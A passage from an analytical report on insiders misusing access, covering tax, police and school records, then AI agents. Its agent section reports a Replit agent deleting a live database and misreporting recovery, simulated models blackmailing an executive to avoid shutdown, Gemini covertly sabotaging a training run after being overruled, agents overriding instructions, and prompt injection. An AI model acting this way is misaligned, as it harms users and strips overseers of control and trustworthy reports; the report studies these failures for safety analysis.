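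Verizon's other figures allow a rough estimate for people who still work for the organization. Internal actors were involved in 12 percent of the 22,345 breaches with a known actor. Allowing for rounding, that is between about 2,570 and 2,790 breaches. Misuse, errors and lost or stolen devices account for about 2,590 of them, assuming that no breach belongs to two of these categories. That leaves at most about 200 breaches in which current staff could have used a colleague's password, a back door or some other route. Even if they did so in all 200, misuse would still make up

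766 / (766 + 200) = 79 percent

of deliberate breaches by current staff. Without the convenience cases, it would be about 60 percent (306 of 506).

This is some evidence that employees who leak or steal data mostly use their own access, but it has a serious weakness, because investigators may mistake an insider who uses a stolen password for an outside hacker. The estimate also leaves out all former employees and any fraud or sabotage in which no data got out. It can't be compared directly with CERT's percentages because they measure different things.

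### Were the North Korean IT workers entitled to their access?

Another chapter of the 2026 edition describes North Korean IT workers who used stolen identities to get remote jobs. Employers gave them accounts without knowing who they were. Local accomplices kept the company laptops running in "laptop farms" in the right region, so that the workers appeared to be there. The workers passed technical interviews and did the work, and some employers were surprised to find that the impostors were among their best new recruits.

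Verizon estimates that the scheme has used about 15,000 stolen identities and that a typical worker uses three to five at a time. That implies 3,000 to 5,000 workers, which Verizon describes as "in the low thousands" and very uncertain. The true number could be lower if workers discard old identities and take new ones. The workers have mostly sought programming jobs, especially in front-end development, blockchain and full-stack engineering, but have begun applying for jobs in human resources and marketing.

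These workers were arguably entitled to their access. The employer deliberately created each account for the person who would do the job, and chose permissions to suit the work. Nobody stole a password or opened a back door. The company's software treats a North Korean developer's commits the same as any other developer's.

The case against is that the employer meant to give access to the person named on the application. It would have refused had it known the truth, not least because the salary might go to the North Korean government. Consent means little when someone gets it by lying about who they are. The network engineer who invented an employee and persuaded the IT department to activate a token had no better claim to his access, and his case counts as bypass.

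Unlike the engineer's fictitious colleague, who had no job that required the access, the North Korean worker had a real job, and the employer had knowingly approved an account for whoever was doing it. The worker is best described as having permission for the access without being entitled to it. In the table of routes, this is closest to job-needed access, because the access was current and the work required it, but anyone counting such cases should list them separately.

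Getting access under false pretences is also different from misusing it. Most of the activity Verizon reviewed was aimed at earning salaries. A worker who only writes the code he was hired to write defrauded his employer at the interview, but he then uses the company's systems as the company wants. If he also copies the source code or lets state hackers in, that is a much clearer misuse of access. Some people in the industry suspect that the workers help other North Korean groups get in, but Verizon did not have enough data to confirm it.

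Counting 3,000 such hires as misuse would add nearly four times as many cases as there are breaches in the privilege-misuse chapter (766), though many of the hires may not have involved any loss of data.

Tighter permissions would limit what an impostor could reach, but they wouldn't help identify him. Verizon instead advises employers to examine applicants' backgrounds more closely and verify their identity at several points in the hiring process. According to Verizon's review of the year, Amazon stopped more than 1,800 attempts by North Korean workers to infiltrate the company after noticing a 110-millisecond delay in their keystrokes.

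## Improper access to tax, police and school records

A tax clerk who looks up her ex-husband's income usually steals no money and damages no files. Prosecutors seldom take such cases, so few appear in the court and Secret Service records that supplied much of CERT's collection. Tax inspectors, police watchdogs and data protection regulators do record them, and their figures include many people who were only curious.

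### What "unauthorized" means at the tax agency

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, has looked for this kind of misuse for more than 30 years. According to its manual, it began analysing its audit trails (logs of who opened which record) after concerns arose in 1993. In 1997 the Taxpayer Browsing Protection Act made it a crime for staff to inspect taxpayers' records willfully and without authorization. Unlike the hacking law in *Van Buren*, the Act covers lookups that staff had the computer access to make.

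The U.S. Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains the IRS's rule on access to taxpayer records in *IRS Security of Taxpayer Information* (2022). Access is unauthorized if it is not part of the employee's assigned duties or if another rule forbids it. If an employee mistypes a taxpayer's number and opens the wrong return, the access is inadvertent and is not a willful violation.

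Staff at the agency's service centres answer questions about tax accounts and adjust them. They need to be able to open the records of anyone who gets in touch, so the software will usually also let them open a neighbour's return. "Unauthorized" here usually means that the employee had no work reason to look, not that they got past a control, so most of these cases are probably authorized misuse.

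The IRS also bars employees from accessing the records of people close to them, including spouses, former spouses, parents, close friends and anyone in their household. A permission system could block an employee's access to their own return, but it could not reliably do the same for the returns of friends and former spouses, because no personnel database lists them all.

### How many tax investigations confirmed a violation

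The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration investigates suspected violations, and the IRS then decides whether one occurred. Between fiscal years 2012 and 2021, the IRS closed 1,694 cases of suspected willful improper access by its employees.

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS confirmed a violation | 462 | 27% |
| The IRS found no proof of a violation | 852 | 50% |
| The employee left before a decision | 380 | 22% |

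The IRS confirmed violations in 35 percent of the cases it decided (462 of 1,314). If every employee who left before a decision had committed a violation, violations would make up 50 percent of all cases. Some of these employees probably left because they expected to lose, and they had time to leave, since the average case took 464 days. GAO also points out that a lack of proof doesn't show that an employee was innocent.

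These percentages are the share of suspected violations that were confirmed. They don't show what share of violations involved authorized access, because GAO doesn't break the cases down by how access was gained. The figures also include attempted access, so the system may have blocked some of the requests.

Between 2015 and 2021, the IRS division that processes most individual returns had about 42 percent of the agency's staff but accounted for about 58 percent of the investigations into improper access. IRS officials said this was because more of its employees have access to tax records for their normal work. This is some indirect evidence that employees who browse records improperly mostly use the access their job gives them.

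Some users may also have kept their access after leaving. TIGTA's *Access to and Safeguarding Federal Tax Information, Investigating Unauthorized Access* (2024) counted 91,661 users with access to at least one sensitive system in July 2023. The agency's records listed 279 of them, or 0.3 percent, as having left. TIGTA doesn't report whether any of the 279 used their access after leaving.

The IRS confirmed both improper access and improper disclosure in only 27 of the 462 violations (6 percent). It suspended 243 of the violators and removed 105, although its policy generally calls for managers to propose removal.

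Over the same ten years, the Justice Department accepted for prosecution 35 of the 2,043 cases of improper access or disclosure that TIGTA referred to it, and 24 ended in a finding of guilt. A collection of convictions would therefore include about 1 percent of the referred cases.

The newer TIGTA figures are similar. From fiscal year 2018 to July 2023, TIGTA investigated 1,028 cases of improper access or disclosure. It never referred 380 of them to prosecutors, who declined 642 and had accepted or were still considering the other six. These years overlap with GAO's, so the two totals can't be added.

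The Washington Times (2024) described the cases TIGTA referred as substantiated and willful. That goes further than GAO's account, in which TIGTA refers a case when it has enough evidence to suggest a violation, and the IRS later decides whether one occurred. Over the earlier decade there were 2,043 referrals and 462 confirmed access violations, so many referrals evidently did not end in a confirmed violation.

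### How the tax agency finds them

IRS employees must report any incidents they learn of, and members of the public can also report them. The agency's cybersecurity office also analyses the audit logs, and a dedicated group at TIGTA searches them for suspicious lookups. GAO doesn't give the number of cases from each source.

The logs have gaps. In a later report, GAO found that as of December 2022 the IRS had left seven tax processing systems off its inventory, which limited its monitoring. GAO's 1,694 cases also exclude contractors, so they don't include the contractor who gave thousands of tax returns to news organizations and was sentenced to five years in prison in January 2024.

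The 462 confirmed violations over the ten years average about 46 a year, or about one for every 1,900 of the 86,290 current employees who had sensitive access in 2023. This is a minimum, since it covers only violations that somebody noticed and the IRS could prove.

### Queensland's police and public servants

The Crime and Corruption Commission in Queensland, Australia, held nine days of public hearings in November 2019 on public servants who misuse confidential information. The commission's *Operation Impala* (2020) gives the number of complaints it had received from across the state's public sector.

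| Year | Complaints | Allegations |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 438 | 713 |
| 2016–17 | 459 | 710 |
| 2017–18 | 492 | 762 |
| 2018–19 | 603 | 1,060 |

(One complaint can contain several allegations.)

Of the seven agencies the Commission examined closely, the police had by far the most allegations, although the number had fallen in recent years. The police had about 15,300 full-time staff, compared with nearly 74,000 people at the education department. Police databases hold more information that a curious person might want to read, but reporting rules also inflate the difference. The police commissioner must by law notify the Commission of police misconduct, and the police figures include those allegations.

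None of these numbers counts proven misuse. The Crime and Corruption Commission warns that an allegation may be vague or prove unfounded, and that a rise in allegations may come from more audits, better detection or greater awareness among staff. The published totals also count looking at information and passing it on together, and don't record whose account the person used.

The rule that officers broke was mostly about their reasons for opening records. In 2016 and 2018, the police commissioner warned staff that opening information unconnected with their duties was misconduct. Officers need broad access to do their jobs, and Queensland's police can search the main database from handheld devices at the roadside. The head of the education department told the hearings that balancing security against a usable database was one of the department's greatest challenges.

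The Commission identified four main drivers of misuse: personal interest, material benefit, relationships and the employee's personal circumstances. One officer used the crime database to look up people he had met through a phone dating line, according to iTnews' *Qld Police officer charged with hacking force database*. iTnews' *Qld public servants told not to 'peek' at personal data* reports that a sergeant was fined for looking up his family, his friends and a well-known netball player.

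The first officer was convicted of 50 "hacking" offences. Queensland's offence of computer hacking and misuse can cover an officer who searches a police database for private reasons, so a conviction doesn't show that anyone broke into a system. The Commission recommended a separate offence for public officers who misuse confidential information.

Charges can far outnumber cases. In 2015–16 the Commission completed 15 investigations into improper access by police officers, which led to 81 criminal charges.

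People whose records employees open out of curiosity can suffer for years. Witnesses at the hearings described stress, feelings of vulnerability and financial loss. The Commission found that victims of domestic violence and well-known people were at particular risk. To protect her identity, one woman gave evidence in a closed session about an officer who had misused her information.

### The Sarah Everard files: 104 people flagged, three found guilty

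A British case shows how hard it is to prove that someone had no work reason to open a file. In March 2021 Wayne Couzens, a serving officer in London's Metropolitan Police, murdered Sarah Everard. Details of the investigation leaked to the press, and the force audited its systems to see who had opened the files. Computer Weekly reports that the audit initially flagged 104 people, 68 officers and 36 other staff, as possibly having looked without a legitimate policing purpose.

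The force sent gross misconduct notices to seven officers. According to the High Court judgment in *Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis v Police Conduct Panel*, the audits had found that these officers opened files for no apparent proper purpose. Six of them went before a misconduct panel, which heard evidence for three weeks.

*Dan Hobbs and Zander Goss represented the Metropolitan Police Service*, a notice from 5 Essex Chambers, where the force's barristers practise, reports that the panel found three guilty of gross misconduct. The panel dismissed a constable, placed a former detective on the list of people barred from policing, and gave a sergeant a final written warning. For another three, it found too little evidence to prove that they had lacked a policing reason. The seventh was to have a separate hearing.

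The Independent reports that the panel attributed the former detective's lookups to "morbid curiosity". She had read very sensitive personal data after the force announced that it had arrested one of its own officers. The panel also said that another officer had been curious about the investigation and stopped looking once Couzens was arrested.

Only 3 of the 104 people flagged, or 3 percent, had a finding of gross misconduct against them after the first hearing. That doesn't establish whether the other 101 had good reasons. An audit log can show which account opened a file and when, but to find out why, investigators have to compare the lookup with the officer's duties that day and listen to the officer's explanation.

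One common explanation for opening records is "self-briefing", which means reading about an incident to prepare for work. At the Nottingham Inquiry (2026), a public inquiry into attacks in the city in 2023, a police witness said that self-briefing was no excuse. The witness had seen an email that gave it as the reason people opened records about the attacks. But some self-briefing is useful, since an officer about to search for a suspect should know what the suspect looks like.

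The count also depends on whether anybody audits access. Nottinghamshire Police had known since September 2023 that a special constable had watched footage of the attacks without a legitimate purpose. It did not decide to audit who else had done so until March 2026, according to Hello Rayo's *The Nottingham Inquiry has heard that a constable accessed ‘distressing’ footage*. A witness accepted that officers or staff who had watched it improperly might still be serving.

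The inquiry's chair asked whether a senior investigator could control access so that only people who needed the footage could open it. That seems workable for one notorious case, but it would be much harder for the millions of ordinary records that an officer might need at short notice.

There is no obvious source for a British total. The government has said that auditing police systems is a matter for local forces, which use their own monitoring software (Parallel Parliament, *Police*). The quality of that monitoring varies. In October 2025, the police inspectorate told Avon and Somerset Constabulary to improve its monitoring of IT misuse (Jacques, 2025, *Further improvement needed in Avon and Somerset Constabulary’s integrity arrangements*).

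### Schools, where many insiders used someone else's login

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), analysed 215 personal data breaches that insiders caused in the education sector between January 2022 and August 2024. The schools and colleges reported the breaches themselves. The ICO's *Insider threat of students leading to increasing number of cyber attacks* (2025) attributes 57 percent of these breaches to students.

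The ICO also sorts the incidents by cause. The last column below is an inference from its short descriptions.

| Cause | Share | Approximate number | Likely access route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen login details | 30% | 65 | Another person's access |
| Poor data protection practice | 23% | 49 | Mixed |
| Staff sent data to personal devices | 20% | 43 | Job-needed or excess access |
| Wrong set-up or access rights | 17% | 37 | Often excess access |
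| Sophisticated techniques to get past controls | 5% | 11 | Bypass |

(The shares add up to 95 percent. The ICO doesn't explain the rest.)

Students caused 97 percent of the incidents with stolen logins. They had guessed weak passwords or found them written on paper. In one case, a student used a staff login to get into a college's information system, then viewed, changed or deleted personal data belonging to more than 9,000 people. The system held health data and notes on children at risk.

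Three Year 11 students (aged 15 or 16) used tools from the internet to break the passwords and security protocols on their school's system. They said they were interested in cyber security and wanted to test their skills.

The 23 percent for poor practice includes staff who looked at data without a legitimate need, but the ICO doesn't give a separate figure for them. It also includes staff who left devices unattended or let students use them, and a student on a teacher's laptop is using the teacher's access.

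The wrongly set access rights are also hard to classify. If a school accidentally lets every pupil open a staff folder and a pupil reads it, the pupil is using their own account and the system allows it. This fits the category of excess access, although the school never meant to grant that access. If nobody exploited the mistake on purpose, it is closer to an error than to misuse.

Only the 20 percent of cases in which staff sent data to their own devices look like clear authorized misuse. At least 35 percent involved stolen logins or sophisticated techniques instead, so the share of authorized misuse is between 20 and 65 percent. Even the upper end is well below the share one would expect among tax staff.

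The ICO's figures are therefore a counterexample to the idea that insiders nearly always use their own access, but the strength of that counterexample depends on who counts as an insider. The analysis covers anyone from within the organization, including pupils, according to Schools Week's *Pupils behind more than half of ‘insider’ school cyber attacks* (2025). A definition limited to employees, contractors and business partners would exclude the pupils.

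Without the incidents caused by pupils, about 92 remain. About two of those involved stolen logins, and in 43 (47 percent) staff sent data to personal devices. The school staff in the ICO's data therefore resemble the tax and police staff much more than they resemble their pupils.

### Why staff and students take different routes

| | Tax | Police | Schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | IRS employees | Officers and police staff | Students and staff |
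| What their accounts open | Many taxpayers' records | Crime, custody and personal records | Staff: pupils' records. Students: probably little beyond their own work. |
| How cases come to light | Log analysis and reports | Complaints, and audits after a scandal | Schools' own breach reports |
| Most likely route | Job-needed access | Job-needed access | Students: another person's access. Staff: their own. |

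The simplest explanation for the contrast is that only some people can open the records they want with their own account. A police officer who is curious about a neighbour can already search for him that way. A pupil who wants to read a teacher's notes needs someone else's account, and the easiest way into one is a password written on a scrap of paper. The customer service representative who used his supervisor's login to cancel bills was an employee, but like the pupil, he lacked the access he wanted.

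Detection methods probably exaggerate the contrast. When an employee uses a colleague's login, the log records the colleague's name, so the tax figures may miss some of this misuse.

Breach reports have the opposite weakness, because a school is likely to notice when a student deletes records but not when a teacher reads the file of a child she doesn't teach. The ICO's 215 reports may well leave out most cases of staff looking at records out of curiosity. In Queensland's education department, where the Commission counts allegations against employees and not pupils, allegations of misused information rose sharply in 2018–19.

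## Harmful actions by AI agents, sorted by the access they used

An AI agent usually works through access somebody has given it, such as a developer's database login or a company mailbox. It seldom has its own account, as an employee does, so its "own account" has to mean the accounts, roles and tools its operator connected it to for the task. Its rules are often just written instructions that no software enforces.

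Nobody needs to decide whether an agent meant any harm, because authorized misuse doesn't depend on motive.

### Replit's agent and a freeze that existed only in words

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, whose service lets people create software by describing it. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a University of Alicante blog post, he had spent nine days on a front end for a database of business contacts when he told the agent to freeze the code.

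Lemkin had told the agent to always show him proposed changes before making them (SFist, 2025), but it deleted the live database anyway. It also produced false reports, made up user data, and told him that recovery was impossible.

That last statement was wrong. Replit recovered the data, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first.

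Afterwards the agent wrote that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model asked to explain an earlier action will write something plausible whether or not it is true, and this one had just invented data.

The deletion went through, so the agent's access evidently included deleting live data. Excess access is a better label for this than leftover access, since the agent had no need to delete live data during a freeze. The access would be leftover, like that of a dismissed administrator whose account still works, if the freeze had ended the agent's right to change anything. But The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) describes the instruction as one not to change code without permission, which puts a condition on using the access but doesn't end it. Van Buren's department similarly limited his reasons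 for searching but left his login working.

On either reading, the permission check allowed the deletion because nobody had entered the freeze in the permission settings. Read-only access to the live database until the freeze ended would have stopped the agent without blocking necessary work, since nobody has to edit a frozen project. Few human cases have such an easy remedy. A payroll clerk, for example, can't be limited to read-only access because the job requires editing bank details every week.

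### Amazon's Kiro and a role that was too broad

In December 2025 an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate a system that customers used, and that the disruption lasted 13 hours.

Amazon rejected this account in a public reply. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The outage affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it.

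A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro by default asks for authorization before acting. According to employees cited in Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*, Amazon treats its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gives them the same permissions. The employees also said that the engineer did not need a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require.

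Amazon and its employees disagree about the blame, but both say the tool used permissions that somebody had granted. By Amazon's account, that access was excessive. The permission check allowed the change, but would presumably have blocked it if the role had been properly limited.

The broad role explains why the deletion was possible, but not why deleting a live system seemed a sensible way to do the job. It is also unclear from Amazon's reply whether the engineer approved the action or had switched off Kiro's request for authorization. If the engineer approved it, the approval step failed too. These accounts mention no instruction comparable to Lemkin's freeze, so Verizon would probably classify the outage as an error, not misuse.

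Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which is a form of separation of duties. The Stack noted that the company had not said who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

The employees also described an earlier outage involving Amazon Q Developer, an older AI assistant for engineers. Amazon first said that this event had not affected any "customer facing AWS service", then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The accounts differ too much to assign the outage an access route.

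### Blackmail from a company mailbox

In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an experiment called "Agentic Misalignment". It tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies (Particle.news, *Anthropic's Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail*). Each model controlled a company's email and faced being shut down.

In the best-known scenario, the model knew about an executive's affair and knew that it was going to be wiped at 5 p.m. VentureBeat quotes a message in which Claude threatened to send details of the affair to the board and others unless the executive cancelled the wipe. Most of the models whose results the press reported made similar threats in the large majority of runs.

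| Model | Developer | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 12% |
| o3 | OpenAI | 9% |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 1% |

(The last three figures come from adapted versions of the test, so they are not directly comparable with the others.)

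Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports that models in the tests with fictional scenarios also lied, evaded safeguards and tried to steal corporate secrets.

The blackmail is the clearest example of an agent misusing access it needed for its job. The model was given the mailbox to handle the company's email, so it needed to read and send messages. A permission check would let the threat through because the account is allowed to email the executive. Stopping it would require checking the message's content for threats.

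The high rates come from a scenario that the researchers built to leave the models few alternatives. According to FOX 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*, the researchers said the models were willing to take harmful actions when ethical options were closed off. The 96 percent rate therefore does not show how often an agent would blackmail someone in an ordinary office.

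### What newer models do in such tests

Anthropic later reported that training a model on a small set of chats in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas could reduce its rate of misbehaviour on these tests to zero. The result is surprising because the chats involved no tools or company mailboxes. A zero on a known test doesn't rule out other kinds of failure, and researchers have since found some.

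In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran new simulations with 14 models from six developers. They deliberately searched for scenarios in which models would misbehave, and they warn against using the resulting rates of misbehavior to rank the models.

In one scenario, the model is the main research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. It has objected to a planned training run that it believes would leave a model unable to withdraw its consent, but the project lead has overruled it and restricted its right to post in a discussion channel. In one transcript, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then secretly replaced the data the run needed with a file of zeros. The run finished normally without making the intended change, and Gemini's summary didn't mention the substitution. Gemini admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked detailed questions.

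The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without authorization in 19 of its runs and hid the interference in 11. The other 11 models hid an intervention in only one of their 220 runs, but in about 80 runs they blocked or changed the work without permission and told the team. Allowing for chance in a sample of 20 runs, Gemini's true rate of hidden sabotage in this scenario could be anywhere from about 34 to 74 percent.

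The project lead had revoked only the agent's permission to post. The agent could still write to the folder from which the training run loaded its data, and such access is probably part of a research agent's job. A permission check would have allowed the new file, but comparing it with the approved version would have exposed it. CERT's researchers proposed the same remedy for human insiders who tamper with software.

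In another scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company. A lawyer had told the founder not to send investors a final figure until she approved it. At his request, GPT-5.5 sent an unapproved figure to 11 investors, drafted a reply that left out a $35,000 payment to the founder, and removed the payment from a spreadsheet. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes.

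The files were on the founder's own laptop and he had asked for each step, so a permission check would not have blocked any of them. In another run of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 discovered the fraud and used its access to tell the lawyer. It then warned the investors too, although the founder had told it to stop acting. A permission rule can't block the misleading emails without also blocking the warnings, because both go from the same laptop to the same people.

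Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It hid its sabotage in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "agentic insider threat" for a misaligned agent that passes its safety tests and misbehaves only in use, and concludes that no test before deployment can detect one. That conclusion follows from the definition, just as the SEI's statement that all insiders misuse authorized access follows from its own. It is still unknown how many misaligned agents would pass every test, and the simulations by Lynch and colleagues did expose some bad behaviour in advance.

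Lynch and colleagues also describe a similar incident that happened outside a simulation. A maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected a code change from an autonomous agent. The agent then published an article attacking him personally, to pressure him into reversing the decision. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a system that gives agents broad permissions for personal use. If it published the article through an account its operator had connected, it misused job-needed or excess access, and a permission check would have let it publish.

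### A false police tip and other actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed unintended actions by its models during tests and internal use. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and used the tip form to say it might have information. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police.

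Claude's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report as saying that they "did not rule out form submissions". Unless a false tip counts as destructive, Claude broke no stated rule. Lemkin, by contrast, had given Replit's agent a clear rule, but no software enforced it.

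The form on the police website was open to the public, so using it required no permission. Claude was an outsider to the police, but for Anthropic it was an agent using a browser it had been given for the task, so the closest match is access needed for the job.

Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. That fits the task, and Claude left the name and contact fields empty, but a detective reading the tip could not have known that. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

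Most of the other actions were of a different kind. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts all the actions into four categories. The last two columns below are inferred from its descriptions.

| What Claude did | Closest route | What a permission check could do |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server | Bypass | Little, since the flaw let Claude avoid the check |
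| Submitted a sensitive form when it should not have | Job-needed access | Nothing, if the form was open to everyone |
| Reached data that was supposed to require a token or a fee | Bypass, or another person's access | Refuse, if the restriction had been sound |
| Got around the limits of its own web-fetching tool | Bypass | Refuse, if the limits had covered the method it used |

Some of the websites belonged to U.S. government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

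Anthropic describes most of these actions as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction that keeps it from finishing a task, instead of stopping. This counts against treating agents purely as authorized insiders, because an insider such as a tax clerk who browses a neighbour's return is doing something the system allows.

A closer human parallel is a pupil who uses a teacher's login because his own account lacks the access he needs. But a model that can write software has many more ways around a restriction than a pupil or most employees do, so withholding a permission may do less to stop a capable agent.

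Anthropic's collection may overstate how common workarounds are. A reviewer can fairly easily recognize when an agent breaks through a restriction, but an agent that misuses a permitted tool may appear to be doing its job. Investigators of agents often have a transcript of the agent's written reasoning, though, which the police auditors in the Sarah Everard case lacked. Lynch and colleagues treat such transcripts with caution, because the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its action.

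Anthropic has changed its controls as well as its training. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has also built tools that blocked all the described actions in its tests. Anthropic designed those tools with these incidents in mind, so the result doesn't show how well they would handle a new workaround.

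### Prompt injection: an outsider borrows the agent's permissions

An agent can also do harm on behalf of someone who has no access. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, and the agent follows them as if they came from its operator. This works because a language model receives both its operator's instructions and the outside material as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart.

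Suppose the payroll clerk's employer gives an agent access to the staff records and a mailbox so it can answer questions about pay. An outsider sends an email with a hidden instruction to forward everyone's bank details. The agent has permission to open the records and send messages, so if it obeys, the software allows both steps, even though the outsider had no right to do either.

The harmful act uses the agent's own access. That access counts as job-needed if the agent needs everyone's bank details to answer questions, and as excess if it needs only the details of the person asking. From the attacker's side, it is most like using another person's access, except that the attacker never logs in or learns a password.

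CERT's fraud cases include a close human equivalent, in which managers had subordinates carry out parts of a scheme whose purpose the subordinates didn't know. Computer scientists call a program a "confused deputy" when it has real authority and somebody else misdirects it. As with the North Korean IT workers, it is best to count these cases separately from both ordinary authorized misuse and hacking, because an outsider started the attack but the agent's permissions were enough to complete it.

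Least privilege limits how much data an agent can leak. If the agent can open only the record of the employee who is asking, a hidden instruction can't make it send the whole payroll, though it could still send that one record to the wrong person.

### Kinds of failure, not frequencies

| Case | Rule or limit breached | Access route | Would a permission check have refused the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
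| Replit's agent deletes a database | A freeze stated in words | Excess access, arguably leftover | No, because the freeze was not in the settings |
| Kiro causes an outage | Possibly the usual second approval | Excess access | No, because the role was too broad |
| Models blackmail an executive (simulated) | The ordinary duty not to threaten people | Job-needed access | No |
| Gemini sabotages a training run (simulated) | The project lead's decision | Probably job-needed access | No |
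| Claude sends a false police tip | None that anyone had stated | Job-needed access, through a public form | No |
| Claude works around restrictions on real websites | The restrictions themselves | Mostly bypass | Only if the restriction had been sound |

The cases in this table show that agents can fail in each of these ways, but they can't be used to calculate how often agents do. The Replit and Kiro cases became known because a customer and some employees talked about them publicly, researchers designed the two simulations, and the last two rows come from one company's review of its own models.

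Two other Anthropic reviews show how much a rate can depend on what one counts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. A search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found no others as severe. By contrast, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise by Britain's AI Security Institute.

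The first figure, fewer than one in 100 million, has a huge denominator that includes many transcripts in which the model had no internet access and so could not have reached an outside system. The second, 21 percent, comes from an exercise that asked the model to break into a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. Neither is an estimate of how often a company's agent will misuse its access at work. Such an estimate would require a count of agents doing ordinary jobs, with a record of each one's permissions and the access it used when something went wrong.

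## What the figures say about permission-only safeguards

Nobody has counted how often AI agents misuse their access in ordinary jobs, so people who argue about agents borrow from what researchers know about employees. The argument usually has three premises:

1. Most insider fraud and theft uses access the insider was entitled to.
2. A permission check takes no account of purpose.
3. AI agents resemble insiders.

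Each premise is at least partly true, but the premises don't fully support the conclusion that permission-only safeguards will miss most of the harm agents do.

### The counts side by side

| Source | Crime | Sample size | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randazzo and colleagues, 2004 | Banking incidents, mostly fraud | 23 | Used their own login | 43–65% |
| Cummings and colleagues, 2012 | Fraud in financial firms | 67 | Used access they held or had once held | 58–78% |
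| Cappelli and colleagues, 2009 | Theft or modification for financial gain | 77 | Had authorized access and used their own login | 60–75% |
| Cappelli and colleagues, 2009 | Theft for business advantage | 24 | Had authorized access | 88% |
| Cappelli and colleagues, 2009 | Sabotage | 80 | Had authorized access and used their own login | 0–30% |
| Keeney and colleagues, 2005 | Sabotage | 49 | Had authorized access | 43% |
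| Kowalski and colleagues, 2008 | All types, government agencies | 36 | Had authorized access and used only their own login | 43–58% |
| CERT's technology-sector report, 2008 | All types, IT and telecommunications | 52 | Had authorized access and used their own login | 6–50% |
| Verizon, 2026 | Deliberate data breaches by current staff | About 970 | Misused entrusted access | Roughly 79% or more |
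| ICO, 2025 | Breaches in schools and colleges | 215 | Clear authorized misuse | 20–65% |

(The ranges allow for unknown cases or for percentages that may overlap. The tax and police records have no row because they don't say how people got in.)

The shares are high for fraud and theft but low for sabotage, mainly because most saboteurs had already left their jobs. The school figures are low because so many of the insiders were pupils.

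Some of the remaining differences arise because some rows measure whether insiders had authorized access and others measure whether they used their own login. The agreement between rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because eight of the ten rows come from CERT and most of those draw on the same 150 original case files.

### Does most insider fraud and theft use entitled access?

Most insider misuse probably involves access the insider was entitled to, though few of these figures prove it. Among CERT's figures, only the range for crimes committed for financial gain both measures authorized misuse fairly directly and has a minimum above half. Verizon's estimate also supports this, but it includes many employees who only emailed work home.

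Even a reliable finding that most insider misuse involves entitled access would be little evidence of how well permissions work. Suppose 1,000 insiders attempt something harmful, and permission checks block 900 of them. Of the 100 who succeed, 75 use access they were entitled to and 25 get in some other way. A study of the 100 successes would correctly report that 75 percent involved entitled access. Permissions stopped 90 percent of the attempts, but a reader who saw only the 75 percent figure might conclude that they are nearly useless.

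This is a selection effect: the researcher sees only the cases that got past the safeguard. Let *a* be the number of attempts that use entitled access, *b* the number that use any other route, and *s* the fraction of *b* that permission checks stop. The share of entitled access among successful incidents is then

*a* / (*a* + *b*(1 − *s*))

In the example, *a* is 75 and *b* is 925. The table below keeps those numbers and changes only how many attempts the checks block.

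| Attempts blocked | Successful incidents | Share using entitled access |
|---|---|---|
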